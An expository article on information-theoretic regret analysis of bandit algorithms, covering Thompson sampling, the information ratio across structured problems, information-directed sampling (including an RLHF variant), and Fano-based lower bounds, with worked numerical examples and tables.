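Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, lowered the constant by making a small change to Russo and Van Roy's proof. They measured the learner's uncertainty by 2Σ_a √p_a instead of by entropy. This measure is at most 2√K, and under Thompson sampling the squared regret of a round is at most √K times the measure's expected fall in that round. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a bound of √(2KT) for every prior. This is lower than the entropy bound only when H(A*) is above 4 nats, which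 for a uniform prior means at least 55 actions. They also observed that the original proof doesn't need rewards to follow the same distribution in every round, as long as A* is the single best action over the whole run.

| Bound | Depends on the prior? | 16 machines, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5√(KT log T), as quoted by Bubeck and Liu | No | 6,070 coins |
| 14√(KT), Bubeck and Liu | No | 5,600 coins |
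| √(2KT), Lattimore and Szepesvári | No | 566 coins |
| √(K × H(A*) × T / 2), uniform prior | Yes | 471 coins |
| √(K × H(A*) × T / 2), 90% tip | Yes | 218 coins |

The first two figures are uninformative in this example because a learner that pulled a wrong machine in every round would lose only 1,000 coins.

When Russo and Van Roy proved the theorem, they knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior, so they couldn't tell whether entropy was the right measure of how much prior information helps. Shufaro and colleagues later proved such a bound for learners that gather at least a minimum amount of information. It is proportional to √(K × H(A*) × T / log K), which is the entropy bound divided by √(log K), apart from constants. It can hold only for the hardest problems with a given entropy, because Bubeck and Liu's result for a known minimum gap shows that regret stops growing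 in some problems with the same entropy.

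## How does the structure of a problem change the cost of learning?

Unlike the 16 machines, the actions in many larger problems are related. Suppose a manager can fund any subset of ten projects, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. If the manager funds projects 1, 2 and 3 and the result is poor, every other subset that contains those projects looks a little worse too. Russo and Van Roy describe the information ratio as roughly the extent to which trying some actions lets a learner draw conclusions about others.

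The regret bound from the previous section turns the ratio into a number of rounds. The average regret per round is at most √(Γ × H(A*) / T), so a learner brings it down to ε within

T = Γ × H(A*) / ε²

rounds. If the 1,024 actions are equally likely to be the best, H(A*) is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. For a target of 0.05, when rewards span a range of 1, T is 2,773 × Γ. If the actions are unrelated, Γ can be as high as K/2 = 512, and the bound guarantees the target only after about 1.4 million rounds.

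### The same 1,024 actions with more structure

With full feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned. For example, a trader choosing among 1,024 portfolios can work this out from the day's prices if their trades are too small to move the market. Russo and Van Roy prove that the information ratio is then at most ½, however many actions there are.

In the linear problems described earlier, the learner must infer the weights on d known features. The ten projects fit this description if each returns between −½ and ½ and the manager's reward is the total return of the funded projects divided by ten. The manager sees only the total. There are 1,024 actions but only ten unknown weights, and the ratio is at most d/2 = 5.

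The manager may also see the return of each funded project separately, which researchers call semi-bandit feedback. If the manager can fund at most m of d projects at a time and the reward is their total return divided by m, the ratio is at most d/(2m²). With d and m both equal to 10, this is 0.05. This limit is lower than the one for full feedback because each project supplies only a tenth of the reward, while the manager sees its whole return. The bound d/(2m²) requires the projects' returns to be independent, given what the manager has seen. If one economic shock could hit all ten projects, only the linear limit of 5 would be guaranteed.

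| What the learner sees | Limit on the ratio | Rounds that guarantee an average regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, unrelated actions | 512 | 1,420,000 |
| One reward, linear in 10 features | 5 | 13,900 |
| Every action's reward | 0.5 | 1,390 |
| Each funded project's return, independent projects | 0.05 | 139 |

These figures are upper limits, and a learner may need far fewer rounds. For unrelated actions, the √(2KT) bound from the previous section lowers the first figure to about 819,000. Structure still helps, because if one of 1,024 unrelated machines paid 0.6 on average and the rest 0.5, finding it would take on the order of K/gap², or 100,000 pulls, several times the guarantee for the linear problem. Russo and Van Roy report that their bounds for full feedback and for linear rewards match known lower bounds up to a constant factor, while their bound for semi-bandit feedback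 differs from the lower bound by at most a factor of about √log(d/m).

### Why ten features limit the ratio to five

The proof for linear rewards changes one step of the K/2 argument. In the same notation, arrange the comparisons between m_{a|b} and m_a in a square matrix M with one row and one column per action:

M_ab = √(p_a p_b) × (m_{a|b} − m_a).

Each entry measures how much the expected reward of action a would shift if the learner learned that action b was best. The diagonal entries sum to the expected regret Δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the squares of all the entries sum to at most half the information gain, g/2.

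The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. For any square matrix, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. Therefore

Δ² ≤ (rank of M / 2) × g.

With linear rewards, finding out that b is best changes the learner's expected weights from w to w_b, so the expected reward of a changes by the dot product of a's features and (w_b − w). Every row of M is therefore a combination of the same d rows, one for each feature, and the rank is at most d. For the ten projects, M has more than a million entries but a rank of at most 10, which gives the limit of 5. When actions are unrelated, the rank can be as high as K, and the limit is K/2 again.

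### Pass/fail rewards on a logistic curve

A weighted sum of features can be any number, but a pass rate has to stay between 0 and 1. Logistic models therefore put the sum s through an S-shaped curve, which makes the chance of a pass 1/(1 + e^(−βs)). The slope β sets how sharply the curve rises. As s rises from −1 to 1, the pass rate rises from 27% to 73% if β is 1, and from almost 0% to almost 100% if β is 10.

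For years, nearly all regret bounds for logistic rewards grew exponentially with the slope β, even though a steeper curve should make good actions easier to recognise. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024) recount that Dong and Van Roy ran simulations and conjectured in 2018 that the information ratio for Thompson sampling depends only on the number of features, d. *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* (2019) made partial progress with a bound for slopes below 2. That bound depends on the "fragility dimension", the size of the largest set of possible weight vectors in which the best action for each one suits none of the others, which can grow exponentially with d.

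Gouverneur and colleagues found two gaps in the 2019 work. It supported its claim for steeper slopes only with numerical computations, and its regret bound relied on a theorem about a different ratio. They then proved that the ratio is at most

(9/2) × d / α²

for every slope. Here α measures how well the available actions match the possible weights. It is 1 if every possible weight vector has an action pointing in exactly the same direction, and smaller if some have only a poor match. With ten features and α = 1, the limit is 45, nine times the linear one. For a million rounds and β = 10, their regret bound comes to an average loss of about 0.084 per round. Making the curve ten times as steep raises it by only 7%.

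When α is 1, this proves the conjecture, apart from the size of the constant. When some weights have no well-matched action, α is close to zero and the bound becomes useless, so it doesn't settle the general conjecture, which no later paper appears to have proved or refuted. The regret itself must depend on β to some extent, because the 2019 paper also showed that, for some logistic problems, no algorithm has a regret bound that holds for all slopes, grows only polynomially with d and grows more slowly than T.

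### Convex losses

In bandit convex optimisation, the learner picks a point in a d-dimensional region and incurs a loss, knowing little more about the loss function than that it is convex. Because there are infinitely many actions, H(A*) can be infinite, so proofs use a coarser version of the optimal action instead. Convexity still means that the loss at one point limits what the losses at other points can be. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) shows how different two convex functions must be overall if they differ in one place, and uses this to prove that a variant of Thompson sampling has regret of about √T in one dimension.

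In higher dimensions, the open question has been how regret grows with the dimension d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Lattimore's *Improved Regret for Zeroth-Order Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2020) lowered the best proven rate from d^9.5 × √T to d^2.5 × √T, but did not give an algorithm that achieves it. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (November 2026) then reached d^1.5 × √T, the rate Bubeck and co-authors had conjectured. In ten dimensions, these results reduced the factor in front of √T from about 3 billion to 316 and then to 32.

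It is not known whether the rate can fall further. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, proved in July that no algorithm can beat d^(4/3) × √T over long enough runs, which is about 22 × √T in ten dimensions. The rate for linear rewards is 10 × √T, so this was the first proof that convex losses are harder than linear ones. In their construction, the learner gets useful information about the best point only near a hidden tube, so it has to spend many rounds finding the tube first. Lowering the upper bound from 32 × √T toward 22 × √T would require new tools, because Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, proved that the standard information-ratio method can't give a rate below d^1.5 × √T for convex losses in general.

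Bakhtiari and colleagues also showed that Thompson sampling can fail "catastrophically" on high-dimensional convex problems. They could guarantee its performance for one family, monotone ridge functions. In this family, the loss depends on the action only through a single weighted sum of its features, and it is an unknown convex function that never decreases as the sum grows. For these functions they proved a rate of d^2.5 × √T. They suspected that the monotonicity condition was unnecessary but couldn't prove it. Without it, the loss may be lowest at an intermediate value of the sum.

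In September 2026, Li's *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* proved that the cost of learning with Thompson sampling is polynomial in the dimension d even without monotonicity. The proof limits how many loss functions can have best points that reveal nothing about one another. In ten dimensions there are at most 351, and Li constructs a set of 110. If the actions were unrelated, there would be no such limit. The proven rate is d^4.5 × √T, with a very large constant. In ten dimensions, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than 10²³ rounds, so it can't predict the loss in any real run. Li leaves open whether the d^2.5 rate for monotone losses also holds without monotonicity. *Minimax Regret for Bandit Convex Optimisation of Ridge Functions* (2021) had already used a different method to establish a rate of d × √T, the same as for linear rewards,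 so the problem is much easier than either of the other rates suggests.

### Problems where the best action keeps changing

In contextual problems, the best action depends on a context that can change each round, as when a system recommends articles to a different reader each time. The ordinary information ratio can be misleading in these problems. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Papini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which action 1 always has a loss of nearly 1, but the exact loss encodes the best action for the current context: 0.99 if it is action 2, 0.999 if it is action 3, and so on. A learner that always plays action 1 learns each round's best action, so its information ratio stays low. However, its loss is nearly 1 in every round, because what it learns doesn't help with the next context.

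Their solution is to count information about θ, which stays the same from round to round. The lifted information ratio is the squared expected regret of a round divided by the mutual information between θ and that round's loss, given the history, the context and the chosen action. The proof from the previous section then works as before, and the regret of Thompson sampling is at most

√(Γ × H(θ) × T),

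where Γ now limits the lifted ratio. The contexts can come in any order, even from an adversary who has seen the whole history but doesn't know θ.

For pass/fail losses, Neu and colleagues prove that the lifted ratio is at most 2K, or d/2 if the expected losses are linear. The 2K bound can be tightened to K/2, the same as without contexts. The context is fixed within each round, so Russo and Van Roy's argument applies to that round's best action. By the data processing inequality, the learner gains at least as much information about θ as about that action.

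The drawback is that H(θ) replaces H(A*). In the earlier example, where H(θ) was 19 bits and H(A*) was 4, the new bound would be 2.2 times as high. H(θ) may be infinite, but the proof needs only I(θ; D_T), the information the learner gains about θ, which often grows slowly. *BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this for rewards modelled by ensembles of decision trees. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², the lifted ratio is at most 2σ²K. The information about the trees grows only with the logarithm of T, so regret grows roughly as √T. The guarantee covers an ideal version that samples exactly from the posterior, whereas the paper's experiments use an approximation.

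A learner choosing among 16 articles for 1,000 kinds of reader faces 1,000 separate problems if the readers' preferences are unrelated, and it needs up to 4 bits to identify the best article in each. If the same few weights determine what every reader likes, each round helps the learner choose for all of them.

### Several objectives at once

When a learner receives several scores for each action, such as a treatment's benefit and its safety, there may be no single best action. The Pareto set contains every action that no other action dominates, where one action dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (November 2026) show in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* that what a learner must find out depends on how one measures its losses.

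If the learner loses one point whenever it picks a dominated action, information about the Pareto set is enough. Its total loss then depends on how easily rewards distinguish one possible Pareto set from another, measured by a separation κ. Suppose one action always scores ½ on both objectives, while another scores 1 on both with probability either 0.501 or 0.499, and 0 on both otherwise. If the learner doesn't know which probability is right, κ is 0.000002. For any κ up to 1/8, there is provably a two-action problem in which every learner picks a dominated action at least min(T, 1/κ)/32 times on average over T rounds. At this κ, that is about 15,600 times in the first 500,000 rounds, even though a wrong choice in the example gives up only 0.001 on each objective.

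The other measure is the gap, which is how much better some other action is on all objectives at once. Knowing the Pareto set isn't enough for their proofs about the gap. For example, three actions could score (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2.2, 2.2) in one environment, and (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2.2, 2.2) in another. No action is dominated in either environment, so the Pareto set is the same in both. But a learner that considers both environments equally likely expects (2, 2) from each of the first two actions, which makes them look worse than the third. This can't happen with a single objective, because an action that is best in every possible environment is also best on average. Elahi and colleagues therefore use information about θ, as in the contextual case. Their bound for Thompson sampling is proportional to √(K × M × I(θ; D_T) × T), where M is the size of the largest possible Pareto set. They don't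 show that the factor M is necessary.

### Easy problems that Thompson sampling makes hard

The limits in this section apply to Thompson sampling, and a high ratio can come from the method rather than the problem. Suppose one of 1,024 unrelated machines pays a coin with probability 0.6 and the rest pay with probability 0.5, while an additional machine never pays but prints the number of the best one. Pulling the additional machine once loses 0.6 coins on average and identifies the best machine, so the ratio for that pull is 0.6²/6.93, or about 0.05. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it plays only actions that might be optimal. It has to search the other machines by trial and error, and its ratio in the first round is about 508.

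The failures on convex problems are of the same kind, since other algorithms do well there. Thompson sampling can also explore too little in linear problems. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (2021) constructs a linear problem where Thompson sampling's regret grows exponentially with the dimension. In high dimensions, its random draws cluster tightly around their average, so it nearly always picks the option that looks best so far and may take exponentially long to try the best one. This is consistent with the d/2 limit, because that limit leads to a guarantee on average over the prior, and the exponential regret occurs in one specially chosen environment.

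## Can a learner find the best action faster by choosing trials for their information?

Information-directed sampling (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, computes the information ratio before every round and plays the mix of actions that minimizes it. IDS would pull the machine that prints the number of the best one. Thompson sampling also keeps the ratio low in many problems, but only as a by-product of how it picks actions.

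### One round, step by step

Each round has three steps:

1. For every action a, the learner computes the expected regret Δ(a) under its current posterior.
2. For every action a, it also computes the information gain g(a) about A*.
3. It finds the probabilities π(a) that minimise (Σ π(a)Δ(a))² / Σ π(a)g(a), and draws its action from them.

Take the 1,024 unrelated machines and the printing machine from the end of the previous section. Before the first pull, the learner's options look like this:

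| Choice | Expected regret (coins) | Information gain (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary machine | 0.10 | 0.00002 | 508 |
| The printing machine | 0.60 | 6.93 | 0.052 |
| The printing machine with probability 20%, otherwise an ordinary one | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.029 |

The mix in the last row minimises the ratio. It gives a fifth of the information and a third of the regret of always pulling the printing machine, and because the ratio squares the regret, its ratio is 5/9 as large. If the learner pulled the printing machine less than 20% of the time, the information would fall by a larger proportion than the squared regret, so the ratio would rise.

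The best mix never needs more than two actions, however many there are. If we plot each action as a point, with its expected regret on one axis and its information gain on the other, a mix of actions sits at the weighted average of their points. Russo and Van Roy prove that all the actions in a best mix lie on one straight line. Mixing the two outermost actions on that line can produce any average between them, so the learner can drop the others. It can therefore search all pairs of actions (524,800 of them in this example) and solve a small one-variable problem for each.

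Given the same beliefs, IDS's information ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's, because IDS picks the mix of actions with the lowest ratio and Thompson sampling's mix is one of its options. The limits from the last two sections, such as K/2 for unrelated actions and d/2 for linear rewards, therefore apply to IDS, and so do the regret bounds that follow from them. This does not prove that IDS loses less over a whole run, because the two methods choose different actions and so end up with different histories.

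Sometimes the best mix is a single action. In the row of 16 noisy machines with a 90% tip, pulling the favourite has an expected regret of 0.01 coins and gives 0.0018 nats. Pulling any other machine has ten times the regret and gives less than a tenth of the information. IDS therefore starts by pulling the favourite every time, with a ratio of 0.055, while Thompson sampling pulls the others a tenth of the time and has a ratio of about 0.2. Without the tip, all 16 machines have the same regret and information gain, so no mix can improve on Thompson sampling's ratio of 7.4 in the first round.

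### Why the choice must be random

Suppose a learner has two actions. The safe one pays one coin with probability ½, and the learner knows this. The new one pays one coin with probability ¾ or ¼, and the learner believes there is a 10% chance that it is ¾. Compared with always choosing the better action, the safe action loses 0.025 coins a round on average, and the new action loses 0.225.

A learner that chooses based only on its current beliefs, without any randomness, can get stuck on one action. If it plays safe when its belief is 10%, it learns nothing new, so its belief stays at 10% and it plays safe forever, losing 250 coins on average over 10,000 rounds. If it plays the new action whatever it believes, it keeps doing so even after a long run of failures, and loses 2,250 coins on average. A threshold in between doesn't help, because a learner whose prior is just below the threshold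 never tries the new action.

IDS avoids this by randomizing its choice. In this problem, its formula gives a probability of p/(1 − 2p) for playing the new action when its belief p in the better case is below a third, and it always plays the new action when p is higher. At 10%, that is one round in eight, slightly more often than the one in ten of Thompson sampling. The probability never reaches zero, however low the belief falls. The regret bound for two actions guarantees a loss of at most 57 coins over 10,000 rounds.

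A method called the knowledge gradient also fails in this example. It values a trial by how much the trial is expected to improve the next choice. When p is 25% or lower, a single success can't raise the new action's expected reward above ½, so one trial never changes the choice. The method therefore gives the trial no value and always chooses the safe action. IDS does value the trial, because a success still changes the probability that each action is best.

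### Learning from actions that can't be the best

Russo and Van Roy's first example of this has K ordinary actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. An extra action, number 0, has reward 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the action with reward 1. Action 0 can't be the best because its reward is at most ½, but that reward reveals θ exactly.

With 16 ordinary actions, Thompson sampling tries them one by one and loses 7.5 on average before it finds the rewarding one. IDS plays action 0 once, loses 0.89 on average, and plays the best action from then on. It doesn't need to randomize between actions here, because action 0 gives more information than an ordinary action and has a higher expected reward (0.11 against 0.06). Thompson sampling skips action 0 even though it has the highest expected reward in the first round, just as it skips the printing machine. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB)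 algorithms, which play the action whose average could plausibly be the highest, also skip action 0.

The second example is a sparse linear problem, in which only a few of many features matter. Here only one of d features matters, and the learner doesn't know which. Each action is a set of features. The reward is 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains the hidden feature, and 0 otherwise. The best action is the set containing only the hidden feature, which gives a reward of 1.

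Thompson sampling plays only single features, because only those can be optimal, and each failure rules out just one. IDS plays half of the remaining features together. The reward is positive if the hidden feature is in that half and zero otherwise, so each play rules out half of the remaining features, and IDS finds the hidden one in log₂ d steps.

This binary search has the same expected reward in each round as testing one feature at a time. If n features remain, a single feature gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/n, and a set of n/2 features gives a reward of 2/n with probability ½, so both have an expected reward of 1/n. Testing the set gives a full bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

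The first-round ratios for this problem are

- Thompson sampling: (1 − 1/d)² / [(1/d) ln d + (1 − 1/d) ln(d/(d − 1))], which is close to d/ln d when d is large;
- IDS: (1 − 1/d)² / ln 2, which is close to 1.44.

With 1,024 features, these are 129 and 1.44. IDS finds the feature in 10 rounds and loses about 9 units of reward in total. Thompson sampling may need 1,024 rounds and loses about 512 units on average.

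A shop that recommends products faces a similar problem when it doesn't know which of 100 types a customer belongs to. If it can show ten products at a time, the best display for a known type is ten products for that type. Thompson sampling therefore always shows ten products for one type, and rules out one type per visit. IDS shows products for ten different types, so it needs at most about ten visits to find the customer's type. When customers reliably pick a product that suits them, the first-round information ratio is 17.5 for Thompson sampling and 2.5 for IDS.

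These three examples have little or no noise, and Russo and Van Roy chose them to show IDS at its best. The examples establish that the gap between the two methods can grow without limit as a problem gets larger.

### Simulations on ordinary problems

Russo and Van Roy also ran simulations on three standard problems, where Thompson sampling and UCB algorithms already do well:

- the ten pay-or-nothing machines from the earlier test of Thompson sampling, over 1,000 rounds;
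- ten machines whose rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and whose averages come from a normal distribution with variance 1;
- a linear problem with 30 actions, five features and normal noise.

Each figure below is the average total regret, usually over 2,000 runs. Bayes UCB is a UCB algorithm that computes its upper limits from the posterior. The extended knowledge gradient also evaluates trying the same action many times in a row.

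| Method | Pays or not | Normal rewards | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| Extended knowledge gradient | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

IDS lost between 15% and 36% less than Thompson sampling, using an approximation described below for the last two columns. On normal rewards, the extended knowledge gradient did better than IDS, but that method is given the number of rounds remaining. A UCB algorithm (53.8) also did better there, after Russo and Van Roy had tried many values of its main constant and kept the best.

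IDS is riskier than Thompson sampling, which the averages don't show. With normal rewards, the median loss was 39 for IDS and 62 for Thompson sampling, but in the worst 5% of runs IDS lost at least 158 and Thompson sampling at least 127. IDS explores less, which usually reduces its regret but occasionally leaves it playing the wrong machine for a long time.

In theory, the gains on unrelated machines can't be very large. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021), in *A Bit Better?*, study K machines, one of which is slightly better than the rest, like the row of 16. They prove that such problems have a round in which every possible mix has a ratio of at least K/20. The general limit is K/2, so choosing trials for their information can lower the worst-case ratio by at most a factor of ten, and the ratio still grows with K.

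They also asked whether IDS would do better with another measure of uncertainty, the sum of square roots that Lattimore and Szepesvári used to prove the √(2KT) bound. With 100 machines and 2 million rounds, the two bounds differ by about 1,500 coins. In simulations with 40 to 100 machines, both versions beat Thompson sampling and differed from each other by less than the margin of error. The bounds assume that the ratio stays at its worst value throughout, but in the simulations it started near that value and fell steadily. The difference between the bounds is therefore a poor guide to which measure a learner should use.

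### What each decision costs to compute

Thompson sampling needs one random draw from the posterior per round, while IDS needs the regret and information gain of every action. For machines that either pay out or don't, IDS must compute, for every pair of machines, the expected reward of one if the other were the best, so the work grows with the square of the number of machines. In Russo and Van Roy's tests, IDS took 0.011 seconds to choose among 10 machines, about 440 times as long as Thompson sampling. With 70 machines it took 0.19 seconds, about 6,600 times as long. This speed is acceptable for a clinical trial but too slow for a busy website.

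Two approximations help. The first replaces the information gain with a variance. In the notation of the K/2 proof, where p_b is the probability that b is the best action and m_{a|b} is the expected reward of a if it is, the variance is

v(a) = Σ_b p_b (m_{a|b} − m_a)².

By Pinsker's inequality, the information gain is at least 2v(a) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an action whose expected reward depends strongly on which action is best must be informative. This version keeps the K/2 and d/2 limits, and it lost 18.1 coins in the first simulation, compared with 18.0 for exact IDS. It may undervalue an action whose outcome is informative in a way that its average reward doesn't reflect.

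The second approximation replaces exact integrals with samples. The learner draws, say, 10,000 possible environments from its posterior and groups them by which action is best. The share of samples in group b estimates p_b, and the average reward of action a within that group estimates m_{a|b}. This works for any posterior the learner can sample from, even if the posterior has no explicit formula. For the linear problem with 30 actions, a decision took less than 0.01 seconds.

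### Uneven noise, long runs and changing contexts

The guarantees so far are averages over a prior. In 2018, Johannes Kirschner and Andreas Krause developed a frequentist version that needs no prior and has guarantees for each environment separately. It replaces the expected regret with a cautious estimate from confidence intervals. Its information gain depends on how uncertain the learner still is about an action's reward. When that uncertainty is small and the noise has a standard size, the gain is roughly the uncertainty squared (*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, 2024).

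They designed it for problems in which some actions have noisier rewards than others. Suppose a learner's beliefs about the average reward of each of two actions have a variance of 1, but the noise has a variance of 1 for the first action and 100 for the second. By the formula for normal noise in an earlier section, one trial of the first action gives half a bit, and one of the second gives 0.007 bits. A rule based only on how high each average might be treats the two actions alike, but IDS also uses the fact that a trial of the first gives about 70 times as much information.

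*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) studies linear problems over very long runs, where the regret of any sensible algorithm grows at least like c* × log T. The constant c* reflects the least regret a learner can incur from a set of trials that rules out every alternative set of weights under which some other action would be best. These trials may include actions that the learner already knows to be inferior. Lattimore and Szepesvári had shown in 2017 that neither Thompson sampling nor UCB algorithms reach c* in linear problems.

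Kirschner and colleagues changed how IDS measures information. Their measure favors trials that separate the learner's current estimate from the alternatives that are hardest to rule out. While the evidence against all the alternatives is above a slowly rising threshold, the learner plays the action that looks best and ignores the resulting data, and otherwise it explores. The researchers prove that the regret approaches c* × log T and never exceeds a constant times d√T log T in any environment. They also found that the learner only has to consider mixing the action that looks best with one other action, so it can go through the list of actions once instead of checking every pair.

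The smaller terms in the long-run bound can grow exponentially with quantities such as 1 divided by the smallest gap, so a learner may have to play for a very long time before the bound is useful. In simulations, this version of IDS was competitive with UCB at first and could be much better later. When Russo and Van Roy proposed the original IDS, they conjectured that it reaches the matching long-run limit for unrelated machines, based on a test with three machines over 10,000 rounds.

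As noted in the 2024 paper, frequentist IDS for linear problems also assumes a fixed, finite set of actions, which excludes a news site whose articles change daily. When there are contexts, the learner must decide which contexts' regret and information to count. Hao, Lattimore and Qin published a contextual form of IDS in 2022. In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), the learner computes regret and information for the current context only, then searches over pairs of actions as before.

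A rule of that kind can gather information at a bad time. Suppose the printing machine costs 0.6 coins today but only 0.01 tomorrow, when the context changes. A learner that looks only at today's context pulls it with probability 20% today. The learner could wait if it chose a plan for all contexts together, by comparing average regret with average information.

### Learning from human preferences

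In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, a person compares two attempts and says which is better. The learner receives this preference instead of the numerical reward assumed so far. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts IDS to this case, aiming to reduce the human feedback needed for training.

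They assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the person prefers the second attempt with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the second attempt's total reward minus the first's. This is the logistic curve from the previous section with a slope of 1. If x is 0.1, the person prefers the second attempt 52.5% of the time, and a learner that knows only the size of the difference needs about 900 comparisons to be 99% sure which attempt is better.

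In each episode, the learner makes one attempt with a fixed baseline policy and another with its current policy, receives one preference, and updates its beliefs. It chooses the current policy to maximise

expected reward + (λ/2) × information gain,

where λ sets the price of information. This weighted sum replaces the ratio, but the two are closely related. For any regret Δ and gain g, Δ − (λ/2)g is at most Δ²/(2λg), which is the information ratio divided by 2λ. A limit on the ratio therefore gives a limit on regret for the weighted sum as well.

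The exact method is hard to compute, so Qi and colleagues also give an approximate one. It adds a bonus to the reward at each step, and the bonus is larger where the environments the learner considers possible differ more in what will happen. A standard training algorithm can then maximise the total of reward and bonus. For a problem with S situations, A actions in each and episodes of L steps, they state that regret over T episodes grows at most in proportion to L² × √(SAT), ignoring logarithms. With 100 situations and 4 actions, this bound is 20 times lower than an earlier one for IDS with numerical rewards.

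It would be surprising if a learner learned faster from one-bit preferences than from numerical rewards, and the proof doesn't show that it does. The information term counts the numerical rewards behind each attempt, which the learner never sees. The proof then equates the sum of these terms with the information in the learner's history, which contains only the attempts and the preferences. By the chain rule, the two are equal only if the unseen rewards would add no information. The bound also applies only after an unspecified number of episodes and assumes that the learner's beliefs settle on the truth. The work is theoretical, so how much human feedback the method saves in practice remains to be measured.

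### Looking one round ahead

IDS weighs this round's regret against this round's information. An ideal learner would plan over all remaining rounds, but that computation is feasible only for the smallest problems, so Russo and Van Roy present the one-round ratio as a substitute. IDS can wait too long to take an informative action. With the 1,024 machines, a learner that expects to play for a long time should pull the printing machine at once and lose 0.6 coins. IDS pulls it with probability 20% in each round, so it takes five rounds on average and loses about 1 coin.

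In *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025) measured such gaps exactly on problems small enough to solve. Their learner chooses between two coins, and later rewards count for less, which makes the game effectively about 100 rounds long in many of their tests. If one coin gives a reward with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, tossing either coin is equally informative. IDS then plays the coin that looks better, which is the optimal policy. When θ is 0.6, its total regret stays near 2.5 rewards however long the game lasts.

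With one fair coin and one unknown coin, as in the example of the safe action, the standard version of IDS was too greedy. The formulas imply that, if the unknown coin pays ¾ or ¼, IDS gives up on it once the chance that it is the better coin falls to about 10%, while an optimal learner keeps trying it until that chance falls to about 3%. Raising the weight on information brought IDS closer to the optimum in most cases but caused too much exploration in others. Still, the regret of IDS grew with the length of the game at the same logarithmic rate as the regret of the optimal policy.

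If a learner only needs to name the best action at the end, it can ignore regret and always choose the most informative trial. Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected loss of its final choice is at most √(Γ × H(A*) / T), which is 0.047 coins for 16 machines and 10,000 pulls. Since a wrong choice loses a tenth of a coin, the bound still allows a 47% chance of error.

This rule can miss the fastest way to find the best action. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a problem in which trying one inferior action twice reveals the best action, but trying it once gives zero information gain. Every other action gives a positive gain, so a learner following the rule never tries the first one.

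A test coin shows how this can happen. Suppose machine A is best if the coin is fair, and machine B is best if the coin always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. The first toss comes up heads half the time in either case, so it gives no information about which machine is best. The second toss does, because a mismatch proves that the coin is fair. A version of IDS based on information about all of θ would count the first toss as informative. The difficulty is greater in many-step problems, where an early action can determine what the learner can observe later.

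IDS also ignores how many rounds remain. Information is useless in the final round, but a learner using IDS would still pull the printing machine one time in five. The knowledge gradient does account for the remaining rounds. On the machines with normal rewards, it lost 9.2 over 10 rounds, compared with 9.8 for IDS, but over 2,000 rounds it lost 80.0, compared with 68.4 for IDS.

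## How little can a learner know and still perform well?

The regret bound for Thompson sampling is an upper bound on how much a learner can lose while it gathers information. This section covers lower bounds on how much a learner has found out if it performs well, and on how much it loses if it finds out little.

### Fano's inequality

Suppose each of K machines is equally likely to be the best, and a learner guesses which one is best after seeing a history that carries I bits about the answer. Fano's inequality limits how often the guess can be right.

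To settle whatever uncertainty remains after the guess, one could ask two questions. "Was the guess right?" has an answer worth at most 1 bit. If the guess was wrong, "Which of the others is it?" has an answer worth at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The second question comes up only with probability e, the chance of a wrong guess. The remaining entropy is therefore at most 1 + e × log₂ K. It also equals log₂ K − I, because the history has already supplied I bits. Rearranging gives

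e ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K.

A sharper version keeps the exact entropy h(e) of the yes-or-no answer:

I ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e × log₂(K − 1).

To name the best of 16 machines correctly 90% of the time, someone needs at least 4 − 0.47 − 0.39 = 3.14 bits.

### From low regret to a guess

An observer can guess the best machine by picking one of any learner's rounds at random and naming the machine it pulled. The chance that this guess is wrong equals the learner's expected share of wrong pulls. If a wrong pull costs a tenth of a coin, a learner that loses an average of 100 coins over 10,000 rounds pulls a wrong machine in 10% of rounds on average, so its history must contain at least 3.14 bits about A*.

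| Expected loss over 10,000 rounds (coins) | Share of wrong pulls | Least information about A* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.88 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 3.14 bits |
| 300 | 30% | 1.95 bits |
| 500 | 50% | 1.05 bits |
| 938 | 94% | 0 bits |

These figures hold for every learner, whether the bits come from pulls, a tip, or both. The floor can't be raised in this example. The tip from the first section, which is right 90% of the time, lowers the entropy from 4 bits to 0.86, so it gives 3.14 bits. A learner that always follows the tip loses exactly 100 coins.

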